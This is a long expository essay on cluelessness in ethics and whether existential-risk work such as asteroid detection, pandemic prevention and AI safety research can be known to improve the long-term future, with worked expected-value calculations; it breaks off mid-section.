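# Whether AI safety and existential-risk work can be known to do good in the long run

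## What it means not to know whether an act does good

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. People who work to reduce such risks often justify their work by its effect on the very long future. If humanity survives the next century or two, it may last for millions of years, so a small change in the odds of survival could matter more than almost anything else a person might do. This justification requires that someone can tell, at least roughly, whether a given piece of work makes the whole future better or worse. Several philosophers doubt that anyone can. They call this problem cluelessness, and it took its present form as an objection to a theory in ethics.

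### Lenman's objection

Consequentialism holds that an act is right or wrong according to how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. James Lenman attacked the theory in his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* with a story that Shiller reproduces in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's act of mercy looks like a catastrophe when judged by its total consequences.

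An act changes who exists later if it changes who has children with whom, or even when they conceive, since a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different sperm and so a different child. That child will do things another child would not have done, which changes further conceptions. Shiller estimates that the number of people affected at least doubles with each generation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the resulting argument in nine steps. The foreseeable consequences of most acts are "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones, so a consequentialist can hardly ever know whether an act was right. Starting the Holocaust also changed who would exist, so a consequentialist could hardly know whether Hitler's decision to start it was right. But we plainly do know that he acted wrongly, so the argument concludes that consequentialism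 is false.

One answer, which G. E. Moore suggested in 1903, is that an act's effects shrink with time. J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Another answer is that the remote effects might be large but cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects both in *Cluelessness* (2016). The number of altered lives grows from generation to generation, so the effects do not die down. They also do not cancel out, because if each effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal chance, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, as in a random walk. A hundred times as many effects typically leave a total about ten times as large.

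Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea, provided that the world contains genuinely chancy events. If a player puts the three of diamonds on top of the deck and then shuffles fairly, the odds for the next card drawn don't change. Two thousand years of chancy history might work like the shuffle. If so, Richard's mercy raised the odds that Hitler himself would exist but had little effect on the odds that someone like him would. Whether physical events are chancy enough for this is an open question, which Shiller does not settle.

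### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves accepts most of Lenman's argument, agreeing that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another. But she replies that an agent can still be guided by expected value, which is the average goodness of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.

Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of altered conceptions, lead to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Not helping her might do the same through an equally plausible chain of events. The agent should give these two possibilities equal probability, so they cancel out in the comparison of expected value, and the choice depends on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, in which the agent does not know the remote effects and has no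 reason to expect them to favour either option.

Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on a principle of indifference, a rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted rule leads to contradictions. Suppose a book is about to come off a shelf where every cover has a single colour. The probability of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one divided by the number of colours if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but argues that some narrower version must be true, because without one nobody could assign even odds to an unfamiliar coin, and statisticians could not start a medical trial from a neutral prior. She admits that she cannot state the narrower version exactly. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction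 between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

The complex cases are the ones that make trouble for charity and for policy. Greaves gives three conditions, for a choice between two acts:

1. There are some reasons to expect the remote effects of the first act to be systematically and substantially better than those of the second.
2. There are also some reasons to expect the reverse.
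3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

A couple deciding whether to have children can easily meet all three, even if they consider only their own happiness. Friederich (2025) discusses this example in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*. Children may bring both a sense of purpose and money worries, and the couple may have no idea how the two balance over a lifetime.

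Greaves's example of a charity is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent deaths of children under five. Saving a child also adds one person to the population for about sixty years, and that person may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents choose to have. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad, and the effect could be bigger than the benefit to the child. The principle of indifference does not justify treating the two views as equally likely, because the arguments for them rest on different evidence, and inconclusive arguments on each side do not add up to a probability of one half.

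Friederich usefully explains the difference between simple and complex cases by how much an effect depends on circumstances. Helping the old lady leads to a particular person's birth only if countless other details of that day stay as they were, and he calls this kind of causation sensitive. Having children or lowering child mortality tends to have certain effects across a wide range of circumstances. This insensitive causation gives people reasons to expect both particular good results and particular bad ones. He thinks the worry about bednets has an answer because such effects are regular enough to study. Poverty and child mortality have fallen for decades without the collapse that pessimists about population predicted. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has also looked into four possible side effects of the nets, including insecticide resistance and distorted local markets, and found none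 likely to outweigh the benefit. So complex cluelessness can be reduced, at least where there is a track record to examine.

One objection is that the three conditions apply to almost every decision. Greaves notes that they cover choosing a job and a government's decision to go to war, and that most people make such decisions somewhat arbitrarily without feeling paralysed. She says that either donors are wrong to be so troubled or the conditions do not capture what troubles them.

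The complaint came up again in the comments on Pablo (2019), *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, which announced a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Halstead pointed out that similar arguments seem to apply to his own self-interest, yet he was not going to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. Max Daniel replied that a person's own life covers a shorter time and provides feedback. Someone who took the wrong job ten years ago can quit, but someone who saved a drowning child can't do much if the child becomes a dictator. That seems right, and it suggests that the problem is most serious when the aim is the good of everyone over all time.

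### Imprecise credences and maximality

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has one exact credence for every proposition. Complex cluelessness then raises no special difficulty, because she can settle on her probabilities somehow, work out the expected values and act. Greaves allows that this view may be correct. Halstead holds something like it, on the ground that there are strong arguments for exact credences.

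Imprecise credences represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the evidence does not favour one distribution over another, both stay in the set. In a case of complex cluelessness, which act has the higher expected value depends on which distribution in the set is used.

This requires a new rule of choice, and the one most often used is maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Greaves calls this the liberal criterion and finds it a little shallow. If every option is permissible, she argues, the agent is like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay, and has no reason to agonise over the choice. She sees more promise in a rule on which it is indeterminate whether a given option is permissible. Mogensen relies on maximality and concludes that many of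 effective altruists' rankings of causes are hard to reconcile with it.

Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001. Let extinction have a value of 0, and let *V* be the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The expected gain from the intervention is then 0.001 × *V*.

If the set includes distributions on which *V* is as low as −1 (a future with more misery than happiness, for example) and others on which it is as high as +10, the expected gain runs from −0.001 to +0.01. The sign of the intervention, meaning whether its total expected effect is positive or negative compared with not doing it, is then undetermined, and maximality permits either going ahead or doing nothing. If *V* instead runs from +2 to +10, the gain runs from +0.002 to +0.01, so the sign is positive and doing nothing is no longer permissible.

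In the first case, the person can't justify reducing the range to its midpoint, a gain of 0.0045, even though most of the range is positive. The midpoint treats the two ends as equally likely, and she has a set of distributions because she saw no grounds for a weighting like that. The first case is also not a tie, because any bonus, however small, would break a tie. If we add a guaranteed side benefit worth 0.0005, the range becomes −0.0005 to +0.0105, and the sign is still undetermined. She differs in this respect from Buridan's ass, whose options are tied, although maximality leaves both of them free to choose either way.

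Interventions have to be compared under each probability distribution separately. Suppose *V* is between +2 and +10, and a second intervention cuts extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points, where the first cuts it by 0.1. The second intervention's gain is between 0.004 and 0.02, which overlaps with the first's range. It is still better, because it does twice as much good for every *V* in that range.

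### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

The gain in the example is the change in risk multiplied by the value of survival, so doubt about either factor can leave the gain's sign undetermined. DiGiovanni (2025) separates the two doubts in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä.

An intervention has outcome robustness if the change it aims at would be good for the whole future under every reasonable way of filling in the details. A range of values from −1 to +10 fails this test, while a range from +2 to +10 passes. DiGiovanni's example of failure is preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems gain permanent control of civilisation against human wishes. He thinks it is unclear whether a human civilisation spreading through space would be better than an AI one, because each description covers many different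 futures.

Implementation robustness is about whether the work moves its target in the intended direction, without side effects that could outweigh the gain. Suppose *V* is still between +2 and +10, but the intervention might do anything from cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points to raising it by 0.05. The expected gain then runs from −0.005 to +0.01, so its sign is again undetermined, even though survival is assumed to be good. According to DiGiovanni, research on controlling AI systems might raise extinction risk if it made AI companies complacent. It might also lower the risk of AI takeover but raise some other risk, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction. He attributes both kinds of doubt to unawareness, which means having conceived of some possible outcomes only coarsely and of others not at all.

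Robustness in this sense is a demanding standard, because under maximality the sign is undetermined if even one reasonable distribution disagrees with the others about it. Much of the dispute is therefore about which distributions are reasonable. In a 2021 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that no reasonable set would contain a distribution on which efforts against AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underrate the ways such efforts can backfire. If he is right, the set contains distributions on which the expected number of lives saved is negative.

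### Why existential-risk work looked like an exception

Friederich reports that Greaves, in a 2020 talk, suggested escaping complex cluelessness by choosing interventions for their long-run effects from the start. Bednets posed a problem because evaluators measured a near-term benefit and left out remote effects that might be much larger. When an intervention is aimed at the remote future, the calculation includes its largest effects.

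She recommended work to prevent extinction and locked-in dystopia. Lock-in means that values, institutions or rulers become fixed for a very long time. Extinction is also a persistent state, one expected to last extremely long once the world enters it, so the effect of changing its probability should not fade as most effects might. The stakes could be huge, since Greaves and MacAskill treat 10²⁴ future people as a conservative estimate.

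Max Daniel took a similar view in the 2019 forum discussion. He thought cluelessness was so pervasive that consequences alone give no valid argument for donating to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Yet he thought people were justified in believing that avoiding human extinction has positive expected value, though he warned that finding this obvious would be a serious error. He still held this belief about extinction when asked again in 2023. He thought some actions that reduce extinction risk are robustly good, but that an attempt to reduce the risk can fail or even increase it.

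Friederich thinks that people who turn to the long term are likely to face complex cluelessness there too, because efforts to reduce existential risk work through several causal paths at once, and these interact in ways that can make the efforts backfire. He still finds a focus on the long-run future at least defensible if the present really is a time of unusually high risk, or one in which lasting values will be fixed, because so much would be at stake.

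## Asteroid detection and the claim that survival lasts

Asteroid detection is the easiest case in which to test Greaves's advice to focus on preventing extinction from the start. NASA classes any asteroid more than 1 km wide as capable of causing a global calamity, and there is growing evidence that an impact in the Cretaceous period killed every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, which tracks objects near the Earth to find any on a collision course. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least 1 km wide. It had also found all those at least 10 km wide in 99% of the sky.

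In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts most claims that long-run effects should decide what we do, but he allows that they may have been the decisive reason for the US Congress to fund this survey. Scientists know a good deal about what a large asteroid would do from past impacts and the physics of collisions. Astronomers can predict orbits a century ahead and have a good track record, while experts in most other fields refuse to forecast that far. The survey's side effects also look small, since observing the sky changes little else.

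### Why most effects fade

A common reason for doubting that anyone can improve the far future is that the expected effects of an act fade. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the difference we can expect from choosing one act over another, given what we know now, shrinks so quickly over time that near-term effects make up most of the total. The actual effects may well grow, as they did with Lenman's bandit, but nobody can foresee them.

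There is decent evidence that effects often fade. Thorstad reports that economists studying the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption half a century later between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects may have lasted much longer. The plough may have changed how men and women divide their work, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the African regions it damaged most. But other researchers have proposed different explanations for many of these findings. Most of the examples also had short-term effects of similar importance, so they don't show that someone should have looked past the short term.

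Forecasting research offers little reassurance either. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney notes that forecasts tend to become less accurate the further ahead they look, and that he knows of no collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy at that range.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in many decisions. They reply that effects would last wherever four conditions hold:

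1. The world has two or more persistent states.
2. These states differ greatly in value.
3. The world is not in any of them yet, but may settle into one or another in the foreseeable future.
4. Something people can do now changes the probability that it settles into a better one.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the grass it rolls back and forth, but if it falls into a hole it stays there. A nudge that determines whether the ball falls into a hole has a lasting effect, though most nudges don't.

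Extinction is almost perfectly persistent, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill count survival as persistent too, since they expect humanity to last a very long time despite the risks it faces. If people's lives are on average well worth living, survival is better than extinction at every later moment. A large asteroid could cause extinction this century. Finding it early would make survival more likely by giving people a chance to deflect it or to prepare bunkers and food stocks.

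Survival fits the conditions less well than extinction does. Humanity is already surviving, which makes the third condition harder to meet, and it could go extinct at any time. The benefit of preventing an extinction lasts only as long as humanity survives afterwards, so its size depends on how long that is.

### The price of further detection

The survey has already found most of the dangerous asteroids, so the useful question is what it would be worth to find the rest. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance that an asteroid of 10 km or more hits the Earth in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would cause extinction with a probability of 1%, and that a warning would let people cut that danger by a proportional 5%. The reduction in extinction risk is then

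(1 / 150,000,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹²

or about 1 in 300 billion. Finding nearly all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most a further $1.2 billion, which is 12 million lots of $100. Each $100 therefore reduces the risk of extinction by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

To convert this into lives, they multiply it by the expected number of future people, for which they use three figures. The lowest, 10¹⁴, is the total if ten billion people live in each century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The middle figure, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the Solar System and no chance of anything larger. The highest, 10²⁴, is their main estimate. They put the number of lives at 10³⁶ if humanity fills the Milky Way, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would be enough to reach 10²⁴.

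The table gives their estimates of the lives saved per $100. The pandemic estimate is based on the assumption that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce a 1-in-22,000 chance of extinction this century by 1%.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, money already spent | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
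| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Further detection is about 11 million times better than bednets on the largest future. On the middle one it is only about 11 times better, so a modest error in any of the inputs could reverse the result. On the smallest, bednets are about 900 times better. The two are equal if there will be roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ future people, which is ten billion per century for 900 million years. That is nearly as long as the Earth will stay habitable, so the case for detection depends heavily on some chance that people will live elsewhere or in far greater numbers.

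The inputs are also much less certain than the simple multiplication suggests. Greaves and colleagues use a different estimate, from Matheny in 2007, in which a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. With 10¹⁴ future people, this comes to $400 per life saved. With the newer figures and the same future population, further detection costs about $3.6 million per life saved, which is 9,000 times as much. Nearly all of the gap comes from the risk of extinction by asteroid, which is 15,000 times higher in Matheny's estimate. Some of the difference may be real progress, because a survey that finds no asteroid on a collision course is a reason to lower the estimated risk.

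Thorstad estimates that the original survey cost about $7 per life if the future holds 10¹³ people, but he appears to have left out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. His stated inputs are one impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that an impact causes extinction, and a cost of $70 million, which together give about $42,000 per life. If the future holds 10¹⁸ people, the corrected cost is about 42 cents per life, so the apparent error matters only if the future population is fairly small.

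### Events that erase the difference

Tarsney asks how long the difference between survival and extinction would last. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in the developing world would yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. Work on existential risk would raise, by some small amount *p*, the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

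After that date, two kinds of event can erase the difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the work saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. Tarsney calls both exogenous nullifying events. Once one has happened, the state of the world no longer depends on whether the original work succeeded, so the work stops adding value.

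Suppose that these events occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The probability that none has happened by year *t* is then e^(−*rt*). In the simpler of Tarsney's two models, humanity stays on the Earth and produces the same value *v* each year until time *T*, when the planet becomes uninhabitable. The expected gain is

*p* × *v* × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* ≈ *p* × *v* / *r*

where the approximation holds if a nullifying event is likely to come well before *T*. The average wait for the first such event is 1/*r* years. The formula therefore multiplies the change in probability by the yearly value and by the number of years for which the change can be expected to matter.

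Tarsney deliberately picks numbers that are unfavourable to long-term work. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour in that time to doing so. $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly today's level. Risk reduction then beats public health only if *r* is below 0.000000012 per year, so the difference must last about 83 million years on average. He thinks this is very demanding, partly because the annual chance that another intelligent species evolves on the Earth may exceed the threshold by itself.

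In his other model, humanity starts to settle other stars a thousand years from now, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, and each supports 300 million people on average. The threshold for *r* rises to 0.000135 per year, so the difference has to last only about 7,400 years on average. Tarsney considers it plausible but not obvious that *r* is below this threshold.

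The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and humanity in the Solar System produces a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold in the Earth-bound model becomes 0.006 per year, or an average wait of under two centuries.

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending another $1 million on asteroid detection reduces extinction risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, a seventh of the *p* in Tarsney's pessimistic example. If humanity stays on the Earth at today's level for the full 500 million years Tarsney allows, and nothing ever erases the difference detection makes, the gain is about 8,300 QALYs, less than the 10,000 from public health. So on these assumptions detection can't do more good than public health without settlement in space or a much larger population on the Earth.

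Anyone unsure about all this should average over the possibilities, and the largest futures then dominate the average. *Summary*, Thornley's short account of Tarsney's paper, gives an example. Suppose we assign a probability of one in a thousand to the model with space settlement. Within that model, we assign one in a thousand to a rate *r* of one in a million per year or less, and one in a million to a future in which each star supports 10²⁵ lives. Existential-risk work is then worth over a hundred billion times as much as public health work, but that whole advantage comes from a combination with a probability of about one in a trillion. Tarsney concludes that long-term work survives his challenge if we are willing to act on such small probabilities, and that otherwise the answer depends on the rate of later catastrophes and on whether humanity leaves the Earth.

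### When the risk never falls

People who work on preventing extinction often say that the risk this century is high. Thorstad argues that this makes their work less valuable than they think, because if humanity avoids one catastrophe, another is likely to follow.

Assume that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that each century humanity gets through is worth *v*. Once humanity has got through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

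*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* / *r*

With *r* = 0.2, this is 5*v*. The chance of surviving this century is 0.8, so the future is worth 0.8 × 5*v* = 4*v*. If a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* = 0.1, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the future is worth 0.82 × 5*v* = 4.1*v*. That is a gain of 0.1*v*, or a tenth of one century's value.

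In general, the programme raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v* / *r*, so the programme is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the risk. A higher risk gives the programme more to remove but shortens the future it protects by the same factor. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's value. Tarsney's Earth-bound formula gives the same answer, since *p* × *v* / *r* becomes *f* × *v* when *p* equals *f* × *r*.

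For asteroid detection, *r* should be the risk from all sources together, since humanity could avoid an asteroid and still die out in a war or a pandemic. If that risk is 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, getting through the present century is worth 50 billion lives. Spending $1.2 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 300 billion then saves about a sixth of one life, while spending it on bednets would save about 300,000 lives. The objection is therefore about the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is 10¹⁴, but a constant risk of 20% per century would leave an expected future population of only about 40 billion.

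The main reply is that the risk may not stay constant. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and many people think that humanity will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in ten thousand in every later century. Surviving this century would then be worth 10,000*v*, so the same two-point cut in risk would gain 200*v*, two thousand times as much as before. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, the cut gains only about 27*v*, because humanity would probably die out before the safe period.

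Tarsney weighs the evidence that the risk to civilisation will fall. People spread over many star systems could survive a disaster that destroyed a single planet, and a civilisation that has lasted another thousand years has probably not been facing very severe threats. But settling space would protect people best against asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, which are arguably minor risks compared with engineered pathogens, nuclear war and advanced AI. Most of the dangers people now worry about were unimaginable a century ago, so new ones may appear as technology advances. He considers a fall in risk plausible but highly speculative. His model assumes a constant risk only after the first thousand years, so it allows for a dangerous period that ends before then.

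None of this evidence is about asteroids. Astronomers know a lot about the chance of an impact, but the value of preventing one depends on other dangers over thousands of centuries, and estimates of those dangers are little better than guesses.

### Where the sign comes from

How long survival lasts affects only the size of the gain. In Tarsney's formula, the average wait for a later catastrophe, 1/*r*, is positive at any rate *r*, so a pessimistic estimate of the future's length can shrink the gain towards zero but can't turn it into a loss. The sign depends on *v* and *p*.

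Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will on average have lives of significantly positive welfare. If the average were negative instead, the same calculation would imply that each $100 spent on detection does harm on the scale of 300,000 bad lives, and a longer future would make the work worse. Persistence therefore answers the objection that the effects fade, but it is no reason to think the lasting effect is good. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that the case for reducing extinction risk depends on one's moral view. Thorstad thinks asteroid work at least reduces the problem of predicting value to a single question, whether humanity's continued existence would be good, and he notes that many philosophers are cautiously optimistic about the answer.

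Tarsney assumes that *p* is positive and sets aside harmful side effects. For asteroids, the obvious one is that technology for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions the worry that detection research will lead to deflection technologies more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, further detection would increase the overall risk of extinction if it raised the chance of extinction through a diverted asteroid by more than 1 in 300 billion, and nobody can estimate the chance of deliberate misuse that precisely.

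Telescopes can't move asteroids, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that the downsides of deflection arise only if the survey finds an asteroid on a collision course. A government that waited until then would build deflection technology only when it urgently needed it, and bunkers and food stocks don't carry the same risk of misuse. A permanent deflection system like the one in Matheny's estimate would be open to misuse all century, although its larger benefit, 1 in 2 million, could outweigh larger side effects. The main reason to doubt that a survey alone does more good than harm is that the lives it protects might not be good on average.

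## Pandemic prevention and the value of a human future

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that someone has altered, for example to make it spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that preventing pandemics saves far more lives per dollar than finding more asteroids, but this estimate too assumes that future people will on average have good lives.

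A pathogen that killed every human would probably leave most other species alive. Another intelligent species might evolve, and civilisations from elsewhere might settle the space that humanity's descendants would have used. So whether human survival makes the universe better depends on what people would do with the future and on what would happen without them.

### Today's world on a larger scale

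Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, judge outcomes by the total welfare of all sentient beings, so extra happy lives make the world better and extra miserable ones make it worse. On this view, nearly everything at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain almost all the beings who might live.

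They begin by imagining that today's world simply spreads to other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, and they report more positive than negative emotions from day to day. Violence has fallen and knowledge has grown, but reported happiness has risen little if at all recently, and mental health problems have become more common.

Animals fare worse. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish. Of all farmed animals, 93% live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than no life at all. There are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders per person. Many small species produce large numbers of offspring, most of which die early and painfully.

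People may stop farming animals, either out of concern for them or because plant-based and lab-grown meat becomes cheaper, though meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, humanity has already reduced their suffering by destroying habitats, and human extinction would end that effect. But if people settled other planets and took wildlife with them, they would multiply the suffering.

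Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough model gives a positive value for settling space if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person on the first rule and a thousandth on the second. It is hard to say what evidence could show which rule is right. Changing other inputs, such as the chance that people will improve wild animals' lives, can also flip the result. Preventing extinction therefore lacks outcome robustness if the future resembles the present.

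### What future people will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on an argument about motives. They argue that future agents, whether our biological descendants or something else, will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so the value of the future depends on how their wishes compare with those we would have after long and well-informed reflection.

Future agents might value the same things we do, things we are indifferent to, or exactly the things we think are bad. If they reflect carefully, they should move towards the conclusions we would reach. If their values drift at random, those values are far more likely to end up unrelated to ours than opposed to them, because only a few of the many possible values are the reverse of ours. For instance, an agent that wanted only to make paperclips would not want to make anyone suffer.

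Indifferent agents can do enormous harm. Slave owners wanted wealth and factory farmers want cheap meat, and the suffering is a side effect. In the future the victims might be digital minds, conscious software that people create to do work, run experiments or provide entertainment. They could far outnumber the agents who control them, and nobody knows whether their lives would be good or bad by default. Evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, because one injury can reduce an animal's reproductive success more than any single meal can increase it, but a designer of digital minds need not copy that feature.

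Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect deliberate effects to matter more than side effects. A mind designed to be as happy as possible would have far more welfare than a mind designed for work that used the same resources. A mind designed to suffer would be correspondingly bad, but they expect far fewer agents to want such minds. They therefore think the value in good futures outweighs the harm in bad ones. They conclude that space settlement is positive on most views that add up welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them, and negative only on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness.

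One objection is that such views deserve more credence than this. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world of very happy people with no suffering can be worse than one where a huge population lives in constant torment, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who avoids it by holding that no amount of mild happiness makes up for extreme suffering will probably think space settlement is bad even if most settlers are happy, because so large a civilisation would almost certainly contain some terrible lives.

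Another objection applies even if happiness and suffering count equally. A very good future may need many things at once, such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety, while intense pain alone is enough to make a life bad. The Sentience Institute lists this "complexity asymmetry" as a consideration in judging whether human expansion would be good. It is a reason to doubt Brauner and Grosse-Holz's assumption that futures run by indifferent agents are worth roughly zero. Suppose that a fifth of futures are excellent, each worth +100, and that indifferent agents run the rest. The average is positive only if the indifferent futures are worth more than −25 each.

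Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter. People have extended moral concern to more groups over time, but someone who predicted continued progress a century ago would probably not have foreseen factory farming, which arose while concern for animals was growing. Digital minds may be harder to sympathise with than pigs or chickens. There is also some risk of deliberate harm, for example if one group threatened to create suffering minds to extort concessions from people who care about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, since conflict leaves everyone involved worse off. Their argument makes large-scale cruelty look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against large-scale neglect.

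Some reasons to prevent extinction do not concern welfare. *Why prevent human extinction?* by Fanciullo discusses recent theories on which humanity's existence is valuable for its own sake. Someone who accepts such a theory has another reason to prevent a pandemic, but would still have to decide how much suffering that value could outweigh.

### How much optimism the case needs

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint without peer review, tests how far the case for pandemic prevention depends on optimism about the future. It uses the $250 billion programme for health systems behind Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed in 2017. The cost of saving one year of life is

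*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the cost of the programme, *N* is the expected number of extinction-level pandemics this century, *L* is the number of life-years such a pandemic would destroy, and *R* is the proportion by which the programme cuts the risk. With *N* at 1 in 22,000, *L* at 10¹⁶ and *R* at 1%, a life-year costs about $55. GiveWell's top charities save one for about $100.

The preprint then supposes that we know nothing about whether life will be good thousands or millions of years from now. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that history is shaped by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. It therefore gives good and bad futures equal probability, so they cancel and the calculation counts only people alive today. Eight billion people with 50 years left each have 4 ×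 10¹¹ life-years in total. On the same risk estimate, the cost of saving a life-year rises 25,000-fold, to nearly $1.4 million.

However, equal probabilities are hard to justify, for the reason Greaves gave about bednets. A range of values on both sides of zero would fit the evidence better than an estimate of exactly zero.

According to the preprint, a slight tilt towards optimism would restore the case for pandemic prevention. If the probability that the saved life-years are mostly good is 50.1%, prevention beats GiveWell's charities on four of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's six estimates. That threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs. Suppose the future will be either entirely good, with probability *p*, or equally bad. The expected gain is then (2*p* − 1) × 10¹⁶ life-years, and with the 1-in-22,000 risk the cost stays below $100 only if *p* is above about 77%. If the future were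 a hundred times larger, *p* would only need to be above about 50.3%. A slight tilt is therefore enough only if the future is very large or the risk is fairly high.

Even if the future is clearly more likely to be good than bad, someone who is cautious about terrible outcomes might not favour preventing extinction. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that we are permitted to use a decision rule that gives the worst cases more weight than expected value does, and that such rules sometimes favour extinction. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth +1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Its expected value is +0.2, but counting the bad outcome double gives −0.2.

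The doubt is whether pandemic prevention deserves effort that could go to other work. It is no reason to try to cause a pandemic, which would violate almost every moral view and would be more likely to damage civilisation than to cause human extinction.

### Surviving with a worse future

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, rejects the idea that people who care about the long run should only work on reducing existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that idea as a rule of thumb: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". The rule works if almost every possible future is either nearly worthless or close to the best. It fails if many futures fall in between, because an act can then change how good the future is as well as whether it happens.

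The essay splits the effect of an act into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Write *P*₀ and *K*₀ for their values if one does nothing useful. The gain from the act is then

(*P* − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P* × (*K* − *K*₀)

where the first term is the effect of the change in risk and the second is the effect of the change in the quality of the future.

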